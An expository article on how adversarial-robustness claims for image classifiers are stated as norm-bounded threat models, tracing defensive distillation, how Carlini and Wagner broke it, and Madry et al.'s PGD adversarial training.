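# Norm-Bounded Threat Models as the Standard Form of Robustness Claims

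## What a norm-bounded robustness claim says

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. In image classification, where much of the research has been done, it is usually an ordinary picture with a pattern added that is too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network already classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a label of their choosing. They got AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, to classify assorted photographs as ostriches with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital image.

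Researchers soon proposed models meant to resist such changes, and they needed a way to state how well the models did. Since about 2017 most of them have used one form, for instance "50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, L∞, ε = 8/255, white-box". CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, including 10,000 test images. The claim means roughly that the model will still classify half of the test images correctly when an attacker who knows everything about it can shift every brightness value in an image by up to 8 levels out of 255, in whatever pattern does the most damage. The form is still widely used. For example, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a way to train resistant models with less computation, gives its main result as 50.45% on the full CIFAR-10 test set at ε = 8/255.

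Most of the phrase is a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a defense without one is either impossible or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no limits could replace the picture. Here the attacker wants any wrong label. Other settings call for narrower goals. The maker of a malware detector, for example, cares when malicious code passes as harmless but may not mind the reverse error. "White-box" describes what the attacker knows, and "L∞, ε = 8/255" describes the changes allowed.

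Fixing these things in advance also limits which attacks can refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense claimed to resist L2 changes of size up to 1.5. Someone who defeats it with a small L∞ change that exceeds this L2 limit has learned something useful about the model, but has not refuted the claim.

### Measuring the change

Write an image as a list of numbers x, the altered image as x′, and the change as δ = x′ − x. Four measures of the size of δ are in common use:

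$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}, \quad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \quad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \quad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

L∞ is the largest change to any single value, L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, and L1 is the total size of all the changes. L0 is the number of values that change, regardless of size. It is not a true norm, because doubling δ leaves it the same. With images, researchers usually count whole pixels for L0, each of which holds three color values. For example, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) lets the attacker change 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image when the target is a model trained for robustness.

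The norm ball is the set of all inputs within a given distance, or radius, of the original:

$$B_p(x,\varepsilon) = \{x' : \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

When the input has only two values, the L1 ball is a diamond, the L2 ball a circle and the L∞ ball a square, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*. If the input is an image, x′ must also be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

Now take a classifier f and n test images x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ. Clean accuracy is the share it gets right with no attacker present. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right at every point of the ball:

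$$\text{clean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i], \qquad \text{robust} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i \text{ for all } x' \in B_p(x_i,\varepsilon)]$$

The ball around each image includes the image itself, so an image that the model misclassifies before any attack counts against both clean and robust accuracy, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Papers normally report both, and they need to, because a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is perfectly stable but right only a tenth of the time. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy for the strongest CIFAR-10 model in its L∞ collection at 8/255. Bunzel objects that a third number is nearly always missing, the clean accuracy of a model trained without regard to attackers. The best such model reaches 99.5%.

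Adversarial risk is the same idea with a general loss L in place of a count of errors, averaged over the distribution 𝒟 from which the data come:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{x' \in B_p(x,\varepsilon)} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, adversarial risk is the expected share of failures, and robust accuracy on a test set estimates one minus that risk. With a smoother loss, one can train a model to reduce the risk, as MIT researchers did with their 2017 models.

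### A classifier with two inputs

We can work all of this out by hand for a linear classifier. Suppose the model computes the score w·x + b with w = (3, −4), and outputs +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. For a point with correct label y, the signed margin is y(w·x + b). It is positive when the model is right, and its size is how much the score can change before the output flips.

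Suppose the attacker has ε = 0.1 and faces a point with label +1. Under L∞ both inputs may move by 0.1, so the attacker lowers the one with weight 3 and raises the one with weight −4, and the margin falls by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Under L2 the best move is straight toward the decision boundary, in the direction opposite to w. Since w has length 5, the margin falls by 0.5. Under L1 there is a total of 0.1 to spend, and all of it should go on the input with the larger weight, for a fall of 0.4. The general rule, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives from Hölder's inequality, is

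$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

so an L∞ attacker meets the L1 size of the weights (7), an L1 attacker meets their L∞ size (4), and an L2 attacker meets their L2 size (5).

Take five test points with signed margins 0.3, 0.45, 0.6, 0.9 and −0.2. The model gets the last one wrong from the start.

| Attacker's limit | Worst change to a +1 point | Fall in margin | Margins that survive | Accuracy |
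| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attacker | none | 0 | 0.3, 0.45, 0.6, 0.9 | 80% |
| L1, ε = 0.1 | (0, +0.1) | 0.4 | 0.45, 0.6, 0.9 | 60% |
| L2, ε = 0.1 | (−0.06, +0.08) | 0.5 | 0.6, 0.9 | 40% |
| L∞, ε = 0.1 | (−0.1, +0.1) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 20% |

The model and the data are the same in every row, and ε is the same in the last three. The radius matters as much as the norm. At ε = 0.05, the L∞ attacker reduces each margin by only 0.35, and robust accuracy is 60%, the same as for L1 at ε = 0.1. Against the same L∞ attacker, robust accuracy is 80% at ε = 0.04, the same as with no attacker, and zero at ε = 0.13. Describing this classifier as "60% robust" is therefore almost meaningless without the norm and the radius.

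### Three thousand dimensions

At equal ε, the ℓ1 diamond sits inside the ℓ2 circle, which sits inside the ℓ∞ square, and this determines the order of the rows in the table. Real evaluations use a different ε for each norm, so the shapes may not nest this way.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values in total. An L∞ attacker with a limit of 8/255 can change every value by that amount, which produces a change of L2 length √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. This is more than three times the customary L2 radius for these images, 0.5, which *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) adopted for its public ranking of robust models. But an L2 attacker with that radius can put the whole 0.5 into a single value, about sixteen times what the L∞ limit permits. Neither ball contains the other, so a guarantee for one doesn't carry over to the other.

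Radii in different norms are on different scales. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, evaluates its CIFAR-10 models at radii up to 0.3 in L∞, 2.0 in L2 and 10 in L1. Published scores also vary with the norm and radius. The models that Bunzel collected average 53.44% robust accuracy at L∞ 8/255 and 76.36% at L2 0.5. The comparison is rough because these are different sets of models, 98 in one case and 20 in the other. Bunzel describes the L2 setting as the weaker threat, so the higher figure is not evidence of better defenses.

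Dimension is also a large part of why small changes work. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that if a linear model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, an L∞ change of ε can move the score by εmn, which grows with n even though the change to each input stays tiny. They trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in 784-pixel images. Its error rate was 1.6%, and it rose to 99% when each pixel was changed by at most 0.25. Their attack moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the loss, as (−0.1, +0.1) does in the table. For a linear model, no other change within the bound raises the loss more.

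### The same image, by assumption

The definition of robust accuracy compares the model's answer at x′ with y, the correct label of x. Nobody has labeled x′, so the definition assumes that every point in the ball has the same true label as x. Szegedy and colleagues say only that this normally holds for imperceptible changes. Croce and colleagues take their radii from earlier work, where researchers chose them so that the label should stay the same.

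Two arguments of different strength support particular radii. Goodfellow and colleagues first argued that because an 8-bit image records nothing finer than 1/255, a classifier should not react to anything smaller. That argument is hard to fault, but it only supports a radius of 1/255, and the usual radius is 8/255. For handwritten digits, where they used a radius of up to 0.25, they argued instead that each pixel records "ink" or "no ink", and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. This second claim about human perception can be tested by asking people, as researchers later did for a digit classifier with proven guarantees.

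If the assumption fails, robust accuracy can penalize a classifier for being correct. For example, if the linear classifier's boundary is exactly the true boundary between the two classes, the point with margin 0.3 lies 0.3/5 = 0.06 from that boundary in L2, so a ball of radius 0.1 around the point extends into the other class. The classifier correctly changes its answer there, but the robust accuracy formula counts this as a failure. A model that kept the same answer throughout the ball would score better, even though it would be wrong on the far side of the boundary.

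### An attacker who knows everything

"White-box" means that the attacker has the model's architecture, its weights and a full description of the defense. Few real attackers have all of this, but the assumption follows a principle from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. Designs leak, and a defense that depends on keeping its design secret then fails completely.

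Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, including the exception for keys. A defender may keep something secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker can't extract it by querying the model. Random noise that the defender draws afresh for every input qualifies, provided the attacker knows its distribution. One fixed random vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Assuming the attacker has full knowledge also saves work, because a model that withstands such an attacker also withstands less informed ones under the same limits on change, while success against an ignorant attacker is little evidence of robustness against an informed one.

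### Why the exact number is out of reach

Measuring clean accuracy takes one run of the model per image. An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model classifies every point in a 3,072-dimensional ball around it correctly, and no practical method checks all of those points.

Besides the number of points, the network itself makes the worst case hard to find. Most image networks consist largely of ReLU units, which compute max(0, z), passing their input through if it is positive and outputting zero otherwise. If we know which units are on and which are off, the network is linear and the worst case is easy to find, much as in the two-input example. But n units have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that no efficient general method exists unless P = NP, by showing that a network can encode 3-SAT, the standard hard problem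 of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each an "or" of three terms.

Their construction turns each variable into an input, 0 for false and 1 for true, and "not x" into 1 − x. Each clause becomes a small subnetwork that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's three terms. The result is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The sum of these results equals the number of clauses only when the input satisfies every clause.

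The remaining step is to force each input, which can take any real value between 0 and 1, to be either 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues require max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to be between 0 and ε, but an input of 0.5 also meets that condition. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be zero fixes this, because on the interval from 0 to 1 that expression is zero only at 0 and 1. The inputs range over an L∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5, so this is a question about a norm ball like the others.

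Later work has ruled out several possible ways around the hardness of verification. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, study shallow networks and networks with few inputs. For a two-layer network with d inputs, the simple method of checking every linear piece takes time that grows roughly as the number of hidden units to the power d. They prove that, under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of 3-SAT, no algorithm does essentially better in the worst case.

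Some cases are easier than the worst case. Katz and colleagues themselves proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. But according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), verifying networks with more than a few million neurons is still a challenge.

Researchers use attacks and proofs to bound robust accuracy. An attack is a search for a point in the ball that the model misclassifies. If it finds one, the image is not robust, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on the altered image. If it finds none, the image may be safe or the search may have been poor, so the share of images that survive an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A proof typically encloses everything the network could output over the ball in a larger set that is easier to compute, then checks that the correct class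 scores highest throughout that set. If the check fails, the image may be vulnerable or the enclosing set may have been too large, so the share of images with a successful proof, called the certified accuracy, is a lower bound.

Suppose a model misclassifies 10 of 100 images before any attack, an attack causes errors on 35 more, and a verifier proves 40 safe. Robust accuracy on those images is between 40% and 55%, because the other 15 are undecided. The gap is often wide in practice. Li and colleagues observe that most scalable proof methods cannot certify high robustness for models trained only against attacks. Croce and colleagues leave lower bounds out of their ranking because they often fall far below the true value.

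Most published figures for robust accuracy are therefore upper bounds, including the 50.45% above, which is the share of images still classified correctly under a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. A stronger attack can only lower such a figure. This gives researchers an awkward incentive to test their own defenses with weak attacks, which produce higher figures.

### One radius or the average distance

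Fixing a radius and counting survivors is not the only way to score a model. One can instead ask, for each image, how small a change suffices to make the model err, and average the answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\min_{x' : f(x') \neq y} \|x'-x\|_p\right]$$

Szegedy and colleagues reported their results this way. For a small network on handwritten digits, the smallest changes they found averaged 0.058 per pixel, as a root mean square. Here too an attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest change, because a better search might find a smaller one.

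The two measures can rank models differently. The five points in the linear example lie at L2 distances 0.06, 0.09, 0.12, 0.18 and 0 from an error, an average of 0.09. A second model with distances 0.11, 0.11, 0.11, 0.11 and 0 would have a slightly lower average, 0.088, but its robust accuracy at radius 0.1 would be 80%, compared with 40% for the first model. At radius 0.12, the second model's robust accuracy would be 0%, while the first model's would be 20% because the point at 0.18 would still be classified correctly.

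On a plot of robust accuracy against radius, the area under the curve is the average size of the smallest change that causes an error, and a fixed-radius score is the height of the curve at one point. A designer who knows the radius in advance can build a model that does well there but whose accuracy drops just beyond it.

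## Defensive distillation: a robustness claim before the convention

Before 2017 researchers used both kinds of score, and they usually took the numbers from a single attack. Szegedy and colleagues used average distance to compare six classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small grayscale images of handwritten digits. A linear classifier whose weights they had forced to stay very small took the largest changes to fool, an average of 0.14 per pixel, compared with 0.058 for the small neural network. Average distance alone would therefore rank the linear classifier first, although it was the least accurate of the six. It misclassified 20% of the test digits with no attacker present, compared with 1.64% for the network.

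They also tested the same network with random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, even though a deliberate search had found changes little more than half that size that fooled the network on every image. Anyone who had tested it only with noise would have wrongly concluded that it was safe against changes of that size.

Goodfellow and colleagues instead fixed the size of the change and reported the error rate under their one-step attack. At ε = 0.25, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, and a similar network trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%. Their own results show that 17.9% was not the worst case. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of digits altered using the ordinary network's weights instead of its own. The white-box attack must therefore have missed some changes that work.

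### Training at a high temperature

Defensive distillation produced much more impressive figures. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it from a technique for compressing large networks into small ones. It changes how the last layer of a classifier behaves during training. That layer, the softmax, turns the network's raw class scores z₁, …, z_N (the logits) into probabilities:

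$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{l} e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose three classes have logits 6, 4 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. At T = 100 they are about 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32, so a high temperature almost erases the differences between their probabilities.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network in the usual way, but with the softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
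2. Run this network on its own training images and record the probabilities it gives each class. These are the soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, at the same high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and deploy the second network.

Papernot and colleagues had two reasons to expect this to help. Soft labels carry information about which classes resemble each other, which should stop the second network from fitting individual images too tightly. They also calculated how strongly the output responds to a small change in input value x_j:

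$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{F_i}{T}\Big(g_i - \sum_{l} F_l\,g_l\Big)$$

Here g_i is the rate at which logit z_i changes with x_j.

With the logits held fixed, a higher temperature T makes the network's outputs less sensitive to changes in its input. The deployed network runs at T = 1, but Papernot et al. expected training at high temperature to build this low sensitivity into the weights, so that it would remain when the temperature was lowered. They acknowledged that this step needed more analysis.

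### From 95.89% to 0.45%

Papernot and colleagues tested the defense with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which some of them had designed earlier. The attack uses gradients to rank input values by how much changing them would raise the network's output for a chosen wrong class and lower it for the others. It then sets the highest-ranked values to a fixed extreme and repeats until the network outputs the chosen class. They stopped the search once it had changed 112 values, reasoning that people or anomaly detectors would notice anything larger.

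Papernot et al. took 100 test images from each of two datasets and tried to make the network misclassify each image as each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per network. On MNIST, the attack succeeded 95.89% of the time against an ordinary network and 0.45% of the time (about 4 attempts in 900) against one distilled at T = 100. On CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

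The limit of 112 is much looser for MNIST than for CIFAR-10. It allowed the attacker to change 14% of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, but less than 4% of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image.

Papernot and colleagues also estimated the average smallest change needed to change the classification, which on MNIST rose from 1.55% of the pixels to 14.08% with distillation. Since 14.08% of 784 pixels is about 110, almost exactly the cap at which the search stopped, the figure probably reflects the cap more than the network's robustness.

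"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" also measured gradients on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 images in the distilled network, compared with 8 in the ordinary network. The paper interpreted this as evidence that distillation had made the classifier smooth, though the measurement looks different in hindsight. It cautioned that other attacks might still work, but considered it unclear how an attacker who knew about the defense could adapt to it.

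In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel extended the claim to the L∞ norm in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. They ran the one-step attack at ε = 0.3 on all 10,000 MNIST test digits and reported that its success rate fell from 88.03% to under 1.5% at T = 100.

### Why the attack had failed

The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke the defense with small edits to the saliency map attack. The main edit was to divide the logits by T before the softmax, but only when computing gradients. Against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the edited attack produced the targeted class on 96.4% of images and changed about 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of images and changed 45 pixels on average. They had tuned the edits for distilled networks, so the comparison doesn't show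 that distillation makes a network weaker, but it also gives no sign that distillation protects one.

The explanation is that training doesn't hold the logits fixed. A network can be confident at T = 100 by producing logits 100 times as large, and it learns to do so because the training loss falls as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. In the three-class example, logits of 600, 400 and 0 at T = 100 give the same probabilities as 6, 4 and 0 at T = 1. Carlini and Wagner checked this on real networks by adding up the absolute values of the logits for each image. The average total was 5.8 for the ordinary network and 482 for the distilled one.

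The last step of distillation returns the temperature to 1. The gap of 200 between the top two logits then gives the runner-up class a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds both that probability and the gradient to zero, so the attack can't use the gradient to rank pixels. Small changes to the image that alter the label can still exist, because multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change their order, and so doesn't change the label the model gives any image. Researchers later called this effect gradient masking and found it in many other defenses.

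One version of the saliency map attack takes gradients of the logits themselves, so nothing is lost to rounding, but it also fails on distilled networks, for a different reason. It gives every logit equal importance, so it rejects a pixel that would raise the target class's logit by 10 if the same pixel would raise a very unlikely class's logit by 15, even though that class would remain very unlikely. Larger logits make such mistakes more frequent.

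Dividing the logits by T should also have made the one-step attack work, but it didn't, and Carlini and Wagner said they could not explain why.

### Searching for the smallest change

They followed the short paper in August with *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which replaces the repaired attack with three new ones, for L0, L2 and L∞. Each looks for the smallest change δ that makes the network output a chosen class t:

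$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p + c\,f(x+\delta) \quad \text{with } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n, \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ 0\Big)$$

The function f is positive while any other class outscores the target and zero once the target has caught up. Because f uses logits rather than probabilities, it keeps a useful gradient on a distilled network. The constant c balances reaching the target class against keeping the perturbation small. If c is too small, the search barely moves from the original input, and if it is too large, the search moves too quickly to the target class and ends up farther from the original than necessary. The attack therefore uses binary search to find the smallest c that works.

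Carlini and Wagner chose this f after comparing seven candidates. Attacks using the best candidate needed changes about a third as large as those using the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which earlier work had suggested most often. A researcher who chose a poor formula could therefore unintentionally make a model look about three times as robust.

Ordinary gradient descent works for the L2 version, which uses the squared length, but not for L0 or L∞. L0 is a count and has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributed least, freezes it at its original value, and repeats until the L2 attack fails. L∞ counts only the largest change, so gradient descent shrinks the change to one pixel while the change to another grows, and it makes no progress. The L∞ attack instead penalizes every change above a threshold and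 lowers the threshold by 10% each time it succeeds.

All three attacks reached the chosen class on every image, for ordinary and distilled networks alike. The 100% is less informative than it sounds, because Carlini and Wagner counted a success however large the change was. The distances are the real evidence. These are their averages for a wrong class picked at random:

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary network | Distilled network, T = 100 |
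| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, L0 (pixels) | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

For MNIST, these numbers directly contradict the earlier claims. The attacker was allowed to change 112 pixels but needed to change only 19. Papernot and McDaniel had reported a success rate below 1.5% at L∞ 0.3, but the average change needed was 0.18, or 0.25 for the hardest of the nine wrong classes.

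Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. This is a little harsh on the CIFAR-10 results, where the L2 and L∞ distances rose by about 80%. The rise could mean that the network was slightly better or that the search for adversarial images was slightly harder. Either way, the L∞ distance of 0.023 is about 6 brightness levels out of 255, and Carlini and Wagner could not tell the altered images from the originals by eye.

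Two further experiments make it hard to defend distillation. Papernot and colleagues had found that raising the temperature cut the attack's success on MNIST from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.45% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner saw the same decline when they reran the old attack. With their own L2 attack, they found almost no correlation between temperature and average distance (−0.05).

The other experiment did not use the distilled network's gradients. They attacked an ordinary network, requiring the target class's score to exceed every other class's by a margin κ rather than just match the highest, and then tested the resulting images on a distilled network. At κ = 40, all the images fooled the distilled network. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough for nearly all the images to transfer, so distillation did make transfer somewhat harder.

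### Three norms, none of them perfect

Carlini and Wagner used three norms for practical reasons. Almost all earlier work had used one of the three. Szegedy and colleagues used L2, Goodfellow and colleagues used L∞, and Papernot and colleagues used L0. The case for distillation rested on L0 and L∞, so an attack in L2 alone would not have fully answered it. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no norm perfectly matches human vision, and they did not say which comes closest. They relied on earlier work for the view that the norms are reasonable approximations, and left the search for a better measure to others.

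Some of their images show why the choice of norm matters. On MNIST, the L2 changes were nearly always invisible, while the L0 changes were noticeable because a few pixels had to change a lot. A digit altered in 19 pixels and one altered by an L2 distance of 2.2 are both "close" to the original, but a person would spot the first much more easily.

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017), who had introduced the defense, agreed that attackers could evade it and that it had destroyed the gradients attacks rely on without reducing the model's errors. They proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 and adds an "outlier" class for suspicious inputs. This time they tested it with an optimization attack based on Carlini and Wagner's, and with adversarial examples transferred from other networks. The variant handled a large share of the one-step and saliency map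 examples up to an L2 distance of 4, but the optimization attack still succeeded at some settings. They called the evaluation preliminary.

### Seventy percent at a radius of 0.7

A clearly stated norm and radius did not prevent this kind of error. In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) had already stated the goal of minimizing the loss at the worst point of a norm ball around each training image. Finding that point took too much computation, so they approximated it with a single gradient step.

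They reported robustness in two ways. First, they measured accuracy on 1,203 altered MNIST digits they had built to fool an ordinary network. Their best network classified 79.96% of them correctly, but an attacker would have built new ones against that network. So they also ran the one-step attack on each network directly and plotted the network's accuracy as ε grew. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cite a result of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 from this work and point out that it cannot be a correct measure of robustness.

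Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no pixel is more than 0.5 away from mid-gray. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to 0.5 can therefore turn any image into the same uniform gray image. The classifier must give these identical images the same label, which is correct for about a tenth of them when there are ten classes of about equal size, so robust accuracy at ε = 0.7 is at most about 10%, however the classifier was trained.

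The one-step attack missed this because it moves every pixel by the full 0.7. It turns a black pixel light gray or leaves it black, but never sets it to 0.5. The reported 70% therefore applies only to that attack. The argument also limits sensible radii to below 0.5 for any task where pixels run from 0 to 1, but it doesn't determine which of those radii to choose.

### What the claims left open

Papernot and colleagues allowed at most 112 changed values, which defines an L0 ball, though they didn't call it that. But they left open how a stronger attack would do, because they measured only how often one particular search succeeded within that ball. A claim that no change of up to 112 pixels would work on 99% of digits would have been false, but everyone would have known how to refute it. The one-step results at 0.25, 0.3 and 0.7 have the same weakness, and the last also allows changes large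 enough to defeat any classifier.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks were far stronger, but they set no radius. An average distance of 0.18 isn't enough to work out how many digits are still classified correctly when changes are limited to 0.1. Szegedy and colleagues had also set no limit on the change, and later attacks improved on their search. Mądry and colleagues complained that defenses like distillation gave no good understanding of what they guaranteed. Their own formulation fixes the allowed changes in advance and scores the model on the worst of them, regardless of which attack finds it.

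## The 2017 MIT models: a norm, a radius and an open challenge

Papernot and colleagues had begun with a training method and then measured how it held up against an attack. Mądry and colleagues, a group at MIT, worked in a different order. They first wrote down the set S of changes δ that an attacker may make to an image. Next they defined the guarantee they wanted, that no change in S should give the network a high loss. Only then did they look for a way to train a network to meet it. One line holds the whole plan:

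$$\min_{\theta} \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[M_\theta(x,y)\big], \qquad M_\theta(x,y) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, M is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause on one image, and ρ is the adversarial risk defined earlier, with the norm ball written as a set of changes. Mathematicians call this a saddle-point problem because it involves minimizing over one set of variables (the weights) and maximizing over another (the changes).

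Mądry and colleagues trace the idea of minimizing the worst case to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on it in the 1930s and 1940s. Shaham and colleagues had already applied it to adversarial examples, using a single gradient step in place of the inner maximum. Much of the MIT paper presents evidence that a longer search can get close to that maximum.

### Attack, training and score

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change to an image that most increases the network's loss. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is a crude way to solve it, and longer searches work better. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low even under the worst allowed change. Training on adversarial examples is one way to solve it. The same formula also gives the finished network's score if the weights are fixed and errors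 are counted instead of the loss.

An attacker and a defender who share a formula can disagree only about how close someone has come to the inner maximum. The dispute over distillation was messier because the two sides had measured different quantities.

### Projected gradient descent

To approximate the inner maximum, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimization under constraints. For an L∞ ball it works like this:

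1. Start at a random point in the ball. For MNIST, this means adding a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3 to each pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the ball. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, set it to the nearest allowed value.
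5. Repeat from the second step.

In symbols, with Π for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

On MNIST, the MIT researchers set ε = 0.3 and took 40 gradient steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR-10, they set ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale and took 7 steps of size 2 during training, then 20 steps of size 2 for the hardest test. Using only the sign of the gradient makes the step size easier to choose, because every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount regardless of how steep the loss is.

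Suppose that for a single pixel, with the others fixed, the loss peaks when the change is +0.1, falls beyond that, and has a second, higher peak at −0.25. At zero, the loss increases in the positive direction, so the one-step attack jumps straight to +0.3, where the loss may be lower than at the start. Starting from zero, PGD climbs to +0.1 in small steps and stays near it. If it starts at −0.2 instead, it can reach the higher peak, which is why researchers run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

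The steps were slightly too few or too small to cross the whole ball. Two points in the MNIST ball can differ by 0.6 in a pixel, but 40 steps of 0.01 cover only 0.4, so a pixel that starts at one edge can't reach the other. On CIFAR-10, seven steps of 2 cover 14 of the ball's 16 levels. For additional tests in a later revision, Mądry and colleagues chose step sizes that let 100 steps cover 2.5 times ε, enough to cross the ball.

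### Training on the worst point found

For each batch of training images, the MIT researchers ran PGD from one random start per image, replaced the images with the results and updated the weights as usual. Restarts were unnecessary because each image comes up many times during training and gets a new random start each time. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training takes roughly 8 times as much computation as usual on CIFAR-10 and 41 times as much on MNIST.

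The worst change depends on the weights, but the update ignores this, so it is not obvious that the procedure lowers ρ. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, justifies the update when there is only one worst change, δ\*. The gradient of the maximum then equals the ordinary gradient computed with δ\* held fixed.

The linear classifier from earlier shows this. Take w = (3, −4), a point with label +1 and the loss −(w·x + b). With ε = 0.1, the worst L∞ change is δ\* = (−0.1, +0.1). Holding it fixed, the gradient with respect to w is −(x + δ\*), or −x + (0.1, −0.1). We can also write the maximum out in full and differentiate that:

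$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b) = -(w\cdot x+b) + \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

Its gradient is −x + ε sgn(w), which is again −x + (0.1, −0.1). For this model and loss, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the L1 norm of the weights.

Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. The loss has kinks wherever a ReLU unit switches on or off, and PGD finds a local peak that may not be the highest. Mądry and colleagues reply that training will almost never land exactly on a kink, and that a local peak is the highest point of some smaller region inside the ball, so the theorem applies to that region. The second reply is a large concession, because training could then reduce the loss at the points PGD finds and leave a higher peak elsewhere in the ball. In their experiments, though, the loss on PGD's examples fell steadily during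 training.

The quality of the inner search makes an enormous difference, as their results for three copies of a wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8 show:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one-step attack | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Altered by the one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Altered by 7-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

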